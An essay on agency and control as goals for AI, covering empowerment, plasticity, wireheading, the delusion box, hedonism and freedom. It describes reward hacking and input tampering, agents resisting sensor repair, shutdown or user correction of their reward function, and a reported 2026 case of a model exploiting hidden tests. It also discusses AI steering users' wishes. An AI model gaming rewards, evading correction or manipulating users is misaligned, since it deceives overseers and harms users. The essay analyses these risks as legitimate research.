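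Frame-dependence is no reason to prefer control to its rivals, though. The number of bits depends on the horizon, the variables, how finely one separates them, and where one draws the boundary. If the boundary encloses both Ruth and her robot, the pair have a great deal of control over the house, but the measure can't detect the robot's influence on her wishes because that influence is internal to the pair.

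### Plasticity, the influence of the world on the agent

The floodgate machine affects the world, but nothing in the world affects its choices. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, argue that an agent needs influence in both directions. They define plasticity as how far an agent's observations influence its actions. For a particular agent in a particular environment, over $n$ steps in which the agent acts first, it is

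$$\mathcal{P} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};A_i\mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Here $A_i$ is the action at step $i$, and $O_{1:i-1}$ and $A_{1:i-1}$ are all the agent's observations and actions before that step. Each term is the number of bits of information that the observations add about $A_i$, beyond what can be learned from the earlier actions. Suppose visitors ring Ruth's bell in half of all hours, at random. Her plasticity is 1 bit an hour if she goes to the door exactly when it rings, and zero if she ignores the bell.

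That 1 bit is also the visitors' control over where Ruth is. Abel and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's influence on Bob's moves is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to hers.

They also prove that an agent's control and its plasticity, measured over the same stretch of time, can't both be at their maximum. Their combined total has a ceiling, which depends on how many actions and observations there are and how many kinds of each. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each of which has a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light follows a random process, so the mouse controls nothing but can learn the most about that process. In the rightmost room, the lever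 fully determines the light, so the mouse has complete control but learns nothing about the random process. An agent can still alternate, learning for a while and then acting.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. This condition rightly excludes the floodgate machine, but it is too strict. In a fully deterministic environment, plasticity is always zero because the agent's actions determine what it will observe. A robot that starts from a known cell in the 25-cell room would therefore not be an agent, however skilfully it steered. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem puzzling, and suggest measuring how much observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions.

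The next table applies the accounts to three of the cases, with the thermostat in a house where the weather is unpredictable.

| Account of agency | Random floodgate machine | Thermostat | Ruth, after the robot has shaped her wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over future states | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Intentional action (Davidson) | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Would adapt if its actions had other effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Not an agent | Only together with its designers | Agent |
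| Influence in both directions (Abel and colleagues) | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |

Ruth passes every test. She has a reason for asking for tea, and she would ask differently if the word "tea" started to bring her coffee. Measuring her plasticity doesn't reveal the problem either, since the robot's steering and an honest weather report both count as influence on her.

### When an AI shapes the wishes it serves

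Ruth may not notice. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, distinguish the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being in control, from actually causing events. In the theory they consider best supported, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what the person then perceives. If the two match, she feels that she caused the result. In another theory, people compare the result with their conscious intention. There is also evidence that the feeling can arise while a person is still choosing, before any result. These mechanisms can misidentify causes, as when somebody presses a dead switch just as the light comes on by itself. They also don't detect where an intention came from. When Ruth asks for tea and gets it, she feels in control, and she did cause the tea to arrive.

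Mitelut and colleagues argue that this leaves people vulnerable to AI systems that are aligned with human intent, which choose the actions they expect a person to approve of, given what she wants. What she wants depends partly on what the AI does, so the AI can earn her approval either by serving her wishes or by changing them into wishes that are easier to serve. As problems become more complex, changing her wishes becomes comparatively easy. An AI can do this without malice or a desire for power, and a person whose sense of agency is intact has no reason to object.

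The researchers illustrate the mechanism with simulations of a person who chooses repeatedly among four options with the same long-run reward. When the value she places on each option drifts at random, she chooses all four about equally often over 10,000 steps. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value to her. The nudge is only 0.005 times the size of the random influence, but she ends up choosing a single option. An AI that knows only her original values does less damage but still narrows her choices.

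The nudge has a larger effect than its size suggests. Random steps largely cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 100 steps' worth, while 10,000 nudges in the same direction add up to 50. The simulation also assumes the crucial link, that a recommendation makes people value the option more, and includes no opposing effect. It shows how an AI that serves a person's intent could narrow her choices, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that such systems will necessarily do so.

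The researchers describe the result as a loss of options, but the simulated person could still pick any of the four at any time, so her potential empowerment hasn't changed. If she has lost agency, as they believe, then agency is more than the ability to control future states.

A reader of the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people typically value agency, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn to protect it. The reply was that biology sets no firm limit on how far human values can shift, so agency needs to be prioritised separately. The objection holds only if the AI can't weaken people's preference for agency along with their other values.

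Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the future availability of goals that promote a person's well-being. They add up the value of each goal, including the person's capacity to achieve it, and propose an extra penalty for any loss, so that a large gain in one goal can't easily make up for losing another. This deals with the prisoner's lights, which would add little or nothing to the total. But somebody has to judge which goals promote well-being, and the formula still doesn't include how Ruth came to prefer one goal to another.

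On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, an action is fully a person's own when she identifies with the desire behind it. This suggests a test. One could tell Ruth how the robot influenced her and ask whether she still stands by her wish for tea and television. Her answer would be useful, but a robot that had influenced her for long enough might have shaped that too.

The first premise is therefore too strong. Control captures the influence that agency requires, but agency also requires having aims of one's own. The argument can continue from the weaker premise that agency requires control, but it then supports maximising control rather than agency, and the difference would matter to designers. An AI that maximises Ruth's potential empowerment has no incentive to leave her wishes alone. One that maximises her effective empowerment even has a reason to unsettle them, because by that measure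 she exerts more control if she wants something different every day than if her wishes are stable.

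## What goes wrong when reward or happiness is the goal?

The argument for control also depends on its third premise, that reward and happiness are hard to specify and that an agent can fake them. The designers of Ruth's robot want a clean kitchen, but the robot maximises a number that a sensor produces. The number usually rises as the kitchen gets cleaner. Problems start when the robot finds a way to raise the number without cleaning anything.

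### Wireheading

Suppose the sensor sends the robot between 0 and 1 points at every step. If the robot washes up, it gets 0.9 points a step, because there is nearly always a cup in the sink. If it sets its own sensor to the maximum, it gets 1 point a step. Over 100 steps, tampering gives the robot 100 points instead of 90, while the dirty plates pile up. The robot has understood its objective correctly, because tampering is the better policy for maximising points.

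Tampering may take time. If the robot gets no reward while it works on the sensor, it still gets more reward in total by tampering, as long as the work takes fewer than 10 of the 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the work could take almost 100. A robot that plans further ahead therefore has reason to put more effort into tampering.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces wireheading to a 1954 experiment in which rats could push a bar to send current through a wire to the reward centre of the brain. The rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). Similarly, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game, and a capable agent could use it to set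 its own score.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this into a general argument. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which can change the agent's observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. A reward-maximising agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, whatever is happening outside.

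The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to this, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box pays at least $p$ on average. Not using it pays at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, because no step can pay more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work gives a reward of 0.9, the agent has to be about 91% sure that the box exists, but if it gives 0.5, 67% is enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored its world enough to be that sure. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that their arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. The agent is also idealised, with unlimited computing power, so the argument concerns what a reward maximiser has reason to do, which existing machines may be unable to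 do.

Agents with other goals have the same problem. An agent with a goal defined by what it observes can program the box to show that it has reached the goal, if this is quicker than reaching it. An agent that maximises correct predictions can make the box output something predictable. Of the four types that Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and using the box hinders this because it shows the agent only what the agent has programmed.

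A robot that has taken over its own reward may still do harm, because it has reason to keep the reward coming. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program, and argue that the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Ruth's robot would have reason to stop her from repairing the sensor or switching the robot off.

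### Judging plans by the present reward function

One reply is that an agent can use its present reward function to score the future each plan would lead to, instead of choosing plans by the reward it will receive. Suppose the robot could rewrite its reward function so that dirty plates earned full marks. It should make the change if it goes by the reward it would then receive, but not if it goes by its present function, which gives a low score to a future full of dirty plates.

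If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and $k$ is the present, the change is

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for agents that can alter any part of their own code. They illustrate it with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. The agent can get this corrected by visiting the user, and it can also change the reward settings itself by walking onto them. A standard reward maximiser sets the reward for both objects to +1 and collects everything.

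Agents that use their present reward function leave the settings alone, but they may still not do what the designers want. If such an agent takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. This design protects a good reward function from accidents, but it also keeps people from repairing a bad one. If the agent instead plans as though its present function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, who can then correct the function so that the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

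The reply also depends on assumptions that may fail. One is that the reward function does not affect the world directly. This fails if people or other machines can read the function, because the agent may then want to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

It also leaves the sensor unprotected. If the robot's reward function is "score whatever the sensor reads", the robot can put a picture of a clean kitchen in front of the sensor without changing the function. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting agent would still use the delusion box, and Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the inputs as a separate problem that needs its own solution. Hibbard proposes calculating the score from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. A robot that knows it has put up a picture still has dirty plates in its model, so the picture doesn't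 raise its score. But the designers then have to identify "clean plates" inside a model that the robot has learned, which is harder than reading a sensor.

### A case of reward hacking from 2026

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It doesn't require tampering. If Ruth's robot gets a point for each plate it washes, it can earn points all afternoon by washing the same plate repeatedly, even if its sensor works perfectly.

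METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counted the model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation instances of cheating.

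The cheating made the test result almost meaningless. METR was estimating the length of the tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

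This is good evidence that a frontier model will pursue a score at the expense of the task, but weaker evidence about reward. METR observed the model during testing, which doesn't show what earned it reward in training, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Another reply is that training on reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Training makes the behaviour that led to high reward more likely. A robot that earned points for thousands of clean plates may have learned a policy for washing plates that doesn't refer to points at all. If it never tampered with the sensor during training, then tampering was never reinforced. Ring and Orseau's agent is different because it chooses every action by predicting its future reward.

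I find this reply convincing against the claim that wireheading is inevitable, but it should give designers little reassurance. While the sensor is accurate, cleaning plates and making the sensor read "clean" earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first policy over the second. If the robot finds a trick that works even a few times, training will strengthen it. The reward function therefore doesn't determine what the finished agent pursues, which may be something nobody chose.

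### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), the best-known defence of reward, Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One of their examples is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do this well, it would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find utensils, enough language to predict a mess from a conversation, and the social skill to encourage young children to make less mess.

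The reward can be very simple if the world is complex enough. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation that collects them. The main evidence comes from games. AlphaZero, a program rewarded only for winning or losing, discovered new opening sequences in Go and learned to play safe when ahead. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn in richer settings. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response, disputes their reliance on a single number as the reward.

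The hypothesis is about which abilities an agent acquires, not whether its goal is a good one. Even if it is true, the objections to reward as a goal remain. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. An agent could become extremely capable by collecting pebbles, but Ruth would still have no use for the pebbles.

They do have a more useful answer to the objection that reward is hard to specify. People can supply the reward themselves, through a thumbs-up, a survey or a spoken remark, which makes it possible to train for "I'll know it when I see it" goals. Nobody has to write down what makes a good day for Ruth, because she can rate each day. The robot then maximises her ratings, so the question about the sensor applies to them too.

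### Measuring happiness

A robot can estimate Ruth's happiness only from her reports, her behaviour or the state of her brain, and it can change each of these without making her life better.

Reports of happiness depend on when and how someone asks. Suppose Ruth would rate her happiness 6 out of 10 on an average afternoon and 8 just after dessert. If the robot switches from asking in the afternoon to asking after dessert, its measure rises by 2 points, though Ruth is no happier. She may also say "nine" because she doesn't want to seem ungrateful, and the robot has reason to encourage such answers.

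Measuring Ruth's happiness by her behaviour is no safer. She might smile out of politeness, and a robot that counts smiles could tell her jokes when she needs a doctor. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If the algorithms are supposed to serve useful content, this would be tampering with the reward.

The 1954 experiment counts against relying on brain states to measure happiness, even though they might seem closer to happiness itself. The current made the rats press the bar, but that doesn't prove they enjoyed it. Everitt and colleagues report similar effects in people treated with brain electrodes. If a scanner picks up craving as well as enjoyment, a robot that maximises the scanner's signal could leave Ruth with a lot of craving and very little enjoyment.

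Combining the measures would make them harder to fool, since a forced smile may not match the scan. But an agent that searches for the highest combined score will also find the cases where all three are wrong at once.

### Changing people instead of their circumstances

The robot can also raise Ruth's score by changing her wishes, as it did when it steered her towards tea and television. Suppose it measures her satisfaction as the share of her wishes that come true, and six of her ten wishes do. The robot could grit the garden path and arrange visits to her sister, which would fulfil two more and bring the score to 80%. Or it could talk her out of the four unfulfilled wishes, leaving her with six wishes, all fulfilled, and a score of 100%, although nothing in her circumstances had improved. Daswani and Leike's formula has a similar weakness, because lower expectations make any given outcome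 count as happier.

Changing a person isn't always wrong. A therapist who helps Ruth stop dreading the stairs changes her too, and most people would approve. Ruth would probably stand by the change if she knew how it came about, so it passes the test drawn from Frankfurt's account. A robot that maximises happiness considers her approval only as far as it affects her happiness, and it will prefer to change her whenever that is the easier way to make her happy.

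A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter, can reply that a bad proxy for happiness is no objection to happiness as the goal. If Ruth smiles at a robot because it frightens her, she isn't happy, and the hedonist would agree that the robot has failed. Doctors still aim for health even though a patient can fake a fever by warming a thermometer on a lamp. Measures of control can be gamed too. In work by Ji and colleagues, a simulated ant scored well by making tiny, meaningless movements.

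If the question is what is good, this reply answers the charge that happiness can be faked. It helps a designer much less, because a machine needs some measure to maximise, and a gap between the measure and the goal matters more when a capable machine is searching for that gap.

The reply also doesn't cover cases in which the happiness is real. If the robot talks Ruth out of wanting to see her garden and she is happier for the rest of her life, the hedonist has to count that as a success. The same goes for a safe drug, or for the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies whatever experiences a person would like. Hedonists can point out that in practice shortcuts often end in suffering, as when a rat stops eating, so an agent that looks far enough ahead would reject many of them. Better measurement wouldn't resolve the remaining cases, because the disagreement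 there is about what makes a life good.

### Approval in 1.5 million conversations

AI assistants already provide evidence on how well people's approval works as a measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employed the two lead authors.

A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This differs from having little control over future states. A prisoner with very few options is not disempowered in this sense if she understands her situation and acts on her own values.

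A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues measured *disempowerment potential*, an exchange's potential to have one of these effects. They compare it to a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands her illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

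One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest for three kinds of potential, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion, for example, includes confirming a delusional belief or supplying fabricated information.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

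The rates are approximate. In a check against human judgement, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of the human rating, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. Severe cases are also so rare that a few errors can distort the rates. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported severe cases of reality distortion.

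To find out what users thought, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the thumbs-up rate for conversations with moderate or severe potential to the average for all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written.

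| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusional belief. | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI. | Above average | Well below average |
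| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. | Above average | Well below average |

Users tended to approve of these exchanges at the time. Approval fell among those who then sent messages that the AI had drafted, and some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Part of this fall is due to the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify these cases. Most people who had adopted false beliefs kept them, and as a group they still gave above-average ratings, even though some had ended relationships or lost money by acting on those beliefs.

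So approval at the time is a poor guide to whether an assistant leaves people well informed and acting on their own values. Asking people later would catch some failures, but not those they never notice. The study mainly measured the potential for harm, so its headline rates are not rates of actual harm. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these are probably underestimates, because people who come to regret a decision may never return to the chat to say so.

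A hedonist could accept all of this and point out that a thumbs-up for a conversation doesn't measure happiness. Some users who regretted their messages described crying, conflict and damaged relationships, which suggests that approval is a poor proxy for happiness too. But the study didn't follow anyone's happiness over time or test whether an assistant that maximised people's control would have done better.

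It is also uncertain how far the ratings push assistants towards such behaviour. Developers often train a preference model to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its predictions as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and let the preference model choose among them. Its choices did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering answers.

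## Is control good in itself, or only for what it brings?

Suppose somebody locks Ruth's garden door in November and unlocks it in March, and she never tries the handle in between. She had less control that winter than she believed, but she felt no different. Philosophers call something good in itself, or intrinsically good, if it is worth having apart from anything it leads to. If control is good in itself, the locked door made Ruth's winter slightly worse, but if control is good only for what it brings, the door did her no harm.

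So far, the argument for control is only that it is useful. A hedonist can accept this and still reduce a person's control whenever that person would be happier with less.

### Control as a means to pleasure

Jeremy Bentham held in 1789 that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, so for him the locked door did no harm. Henry Sidgwick agreed about what is ultimately good, but in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he accepted that it can be reasonable to pursue freedom, truth or beauty for their own sakes. This was only because doing so brings happiness, including the happiness of caring about something without calculating what one gets from it. A follower of Sidgwick could therefore advise Ruth to guard her independence fiercely, without asking each time whether it makes her happier.

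The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses a Nobel Prize to explain hedonism. Hedonists agree that winning one makes a life go better, but only because it causes pleasure. They can say the same of control. An unlocked door lets Ruth reach the garden she enjoys, and knowing that she could go out comforts her even on days when she stays in. But that comfort depends on her belief, so a locked door that she thinks is unlocked comforts her just as much.

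Roger Crisp, a present-day defender of hedonism, tries to explain why people are so sure that things other than pleasure matter. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) he suggests that people may have come to value accomplishment for its own sake because doing so was useful to early human groups. If so, they would believe that accomplishment matters in itself whether or not it does. The same explanation fits control well, since an animal that liked having several ways out would survive more often than one that didn't care. But it also fits pleasure, since enjoying food and warmth helped animals survive too. Hedonists therefore have to add that pleasure is different because anyone who feels it can tell directly that it is good.

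Kraut (2024) discusses a harder case for hedonists, "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If an excellent human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, and the oyster gets a tenth of a unit a year, the oyster's total passes the human's after 80,000 years. Anyone who finds it absurd to rank the oyster's life above the human's probably thinks that a good life contains more than a sum of pleasure. The oyster can do almost nothing, so control could be part of what its life lacks, but so could friendship or knowledge. Some hedonists would also deny that pleasures add up in this way.

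### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine removes the real activity from a life and keeps the feelings. In his 1989 version, a person can connect for the rest of her life to a machine that gives her any experiences she likes. She can feel that she is writing a great poem or being loved, and she won't remember having entered the machine. Other people can have machines too, so she need not refuse for their sake. If only experience matters, she should connect.

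Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave 79 first-year students Nozick's original 1974 version, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Opponents of hedonism infer that reality matters in itself, because that would best explain why people choose it over a more pleasant life. Nozick's first reason for refusing concerned agency directly. He thought people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

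Critics offer another explanation, status quo bias, which is an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. To test it, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in 2010. He told American undergraduates that their lives so far had been a simulation and offered to disconnect them. In one version they would wake up in a prison, and only 3 of 24 chose reality. The often-quoted figure of 13% comes from this version, but it is weak evidence for the bias because the sample is tiny and someone who values reality may still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell.

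Participants in another version learned only that life outside was quite unlike the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay connected. This is stronger evidence of bias, because nothing suggested that reality would be unpleasant. But disconnecting also meant losing everyone they knew, which gives anyone who cares about relationships a good reason to stay. Experiments by another critic, Smith, suggest that this difference from Nozick's case exaggerated the apparent bias. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends the bias explanation and adds that virtual worlds such as Second Life already give people meaning and fulfilment.

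Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about somebody else. His students read about Boris, a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. They were asked whether Boris should now choose the machine or reality permanently. About 55% of 77 students chose the machine. With a sample that small, the figure could easily be off by ten percentage points either way, so this is close to an even split. Weijers concludes that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

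Weijers also changed a detail that bears on control. In an earlier survey (2011), Boris still made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for him. In the later survey, he only felt as if he made them. Support was six points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. If these students thought real decisions were a large part of a good life, support should have fallen further when those decisions were removed. However, the two surveys used different students, and the change was only a few words in a long story, which some readers may have missed.

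People also find it hard to accept the terms of the story. By Weijers's count, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Some mentioned responsibilities to others, which Nozick had asked them to set aside. A study by Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found this kind of failure of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of laypeople.

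Two variations come closer to separating feeling from action. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes a person feel much better without changing her perception of the world. Support for the pleasant option rose from 29% to 53%. It may have risen because someone who takes the pill can still act in the real world, or simply because pills are more familiar than brain machines. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought it a good future to aim for. They may have been imagining boredom, which the machine would not allow, or judging what is right instead of what is good for each individual.

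In a newer form of the argument, Crisp asks readers to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, although one takes place in a machine. More than 90% of the participants in a study by Rowland chose the real life for a stranger, but they couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. Even a fairly confident hedonist would pick the real life, because it is just as pleasant and would be better if hedonism turned out to be false. The case of Ruth's locked door has the same structure, so a strong feeling that she lost something that winter is also only modest evidence.

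The experience machine is an imprecise test of whether people value control in itself. A person who programs it can choose from an enormous range of experiences, and her losses on entering include the truth about her life as well as her influence on the world. She could refuse to enter because of any of these losses.

### What Sen adds

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen separates a person's well-being, which is how well her own life goes, from her agency, which concerns whatever goals she has reason to pursue, including goals that don't benefit her. He also separates what she achieves from what she is free to achieve. Together, these distinctions give four quantities that can vary independently.

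| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Ruth is warm, healthy and well fed. | Ruth's sister recovers, as Ruth hoped and worked for. |
| Freedom | Ruth could be warm, healthy and well fed if she chose. | Ruth could help her sister, or pursue some other goal she cares about. |

If Ruth gives up a comfortable evening to sit with her sister in hospital, her own well-being falls, but she achieves something she values. Sen's best-known example of the other distinction, between achievement and freedom, compares fasting with starving. Two people may be equally hungry, but the one who fasts could eat. An account based only on what people achieve, or only on how they feel, can miss this difference.

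Sen's notion of freedom is wider than control over future states. A person can be free to live as she wants because others have arranged things as she would choose, even if she has no control over them herself. If a public programme eliminates malaria where Ruth lives, Sen counts this as an increase in her freedom to live without the disease. Her empowerment rises only through side effects, such as the strength to walk further, because whether malaria is present still doesn't depend on what she does.

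Sen also distrusts contentment as a measure of how well people are doing. People who have been poor or dominated for a long time often learn to want little and enjoy small comforts, because constant longing would be unbearable. Philosophers call these reduced wishes adaptive preferences. One of his examples is a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine began. Widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, so an official who relied on complaints would have sent the doctors to the men, although the women's situation was, if anything, worse.

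A hedonist can reply that people who have adapted to deprivation are usually less happy than they could be, whether or not they say so, and that hunger and illness hurt even when people are used to them. This reply covers most real deprivation, but not the case of someone who has adapted completely, and Sen holds that she is still badly off.

Measuring control reveals deprivation that contentment hides when the person lacks options, but not when the deprivation lies in her wishes. A woman whose family keeps her indoors has little potential empowerment, meaning the most control she could exert from her current situation, and it doesn't rise if she stops minding her confinement. But because potential empowerment doesn't depend on a person's attitudes, it also fails to detect the deprivation when someone shapes Ruth's wishes and leaves all her options open.

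### Counting options

Judging freedom in Sen's way requires someone to decide which things people have reason to value. Economists have looked for ways to avoid this decision when ranking opportunity sets, the lists of options from which a person may pick one, by the freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that only one ranking satisfies three plausible axioms. Write $A \succsim B$ if set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as set $B$, and assume that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. For finite sets, the axioms are as follows.

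1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. If Ruth can only take a walk or can only watch a film, she has no choice either way.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together they imply

$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \geq |B|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of options in $A$. A short example shows why. By the first axiom, {walk} and {visit} are equal. Add "film" to both, and the third axiom makes {walk, film} equal to {visit, film}. By the same reasoning {film} equals {nap}, and adding "visit" makes {visit, film} equal to {visit, nap}. So {walk, film} equals {visit, nap}, although the two sets have nothing in common, and any two pairs can be linked like this. For different sizes, start from the second axiom, by which {walk, film} beats {walk}, and add "nap" to both.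 Three options now beat two. Repeating these steps covers sets of every finite size.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the rule naive. Suppose Ruth's only option is tea in a red cup. Adding tea in a blue cup would give her two options, and so would adding a trip to the garden. Most people would say the garden adds more freedom. The rule treats the two additions equally because of its third axiom, under which an added option counts the same whether or not the set already contains something very similar.

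Sen objected that this rule ignores how good the options are. It implies that three terrible options offer as much freedom as three wonderful ones, which he found absurd. A defender can answer that having good options is different from having a choice, so a person whose only option is delightful is lucky but has nothing to choose. Carter (2004) draws a similar distinction, between freedom and freedom of choice, and argues that it solves the problems the axioms create. If the only unlocked door in Ruth's house leads to the garden, she is free to go there but has no choice of where to go. The distinction makes the first axiom easier to accept as a claim about choice, but the two cups remain awkward, since even someone who cares only about choice may think they hardly offer one.

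Economists have tried to repair the rule by counting only options whose removal would be a loss to the person, or by giving more weight to options that differ widely from each other. Someone then has to judge what counts as a loss or a wide difference, and counting options was meant to avoid such judgements.

The same objections apply to empowerment. When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach, so it ranks sets of states by their size. This is why the prisoner with a thousand light switches scored higher than the free woman. Anyone who uses empowerment to measure a person's freedom in such a world therefore accepts the axioms.

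The link also extends to uncertain worlds. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, considers a policy maker who ranks social arrangements from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which place in them she will occupy. From axioms on her preferences he derives the sum of an expected valuation of the outcomes and a measure of freedom, which is the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes. For one person it can be written as

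$$W = \mathbb{E}[v(X)] + I(S;X)$$

where $S$ is the person's strategy, $X$ is the outcome and $v$ is the policy maker's valuation. Say she values a walk for Ruth at 3 and a film at 2.4. If she assigns the walk, the total is 3. If Ruth chooses for herself, and is equally likely to choose either, the total is 2.7 plus one bit of freedom, or 3.7, so the policy maker lets her choose. If the film were worth only 0.5, the total would be 2.75, and she would assign the walk.

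Economists and computer scientists arrived at nearly the same formula by different routes. Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom resembles effective empowerment, so it too is zero if Ruth is certain to pick the walk. The most useful difference is that Rommeswinkel adds a separate term for outcomes. Freedom still counts for something in itself, but bad enough outcomes outweigh it.

### Do people pay for control?

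If people value control for its own sake, they should sometimes give up money for it. This is hard to test because people usually also get better results when they decide for themselves, since nobody else knows their tastes as well.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value of making a decision from the value of its results. They found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision about a joint project and delegating it. Each option amounted to a gamble over money, and participants then valued these gambles with no decision attached. Anyone who valued the gamble from delegating more highly must have been giving up money to keep control. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its monetary benefits.

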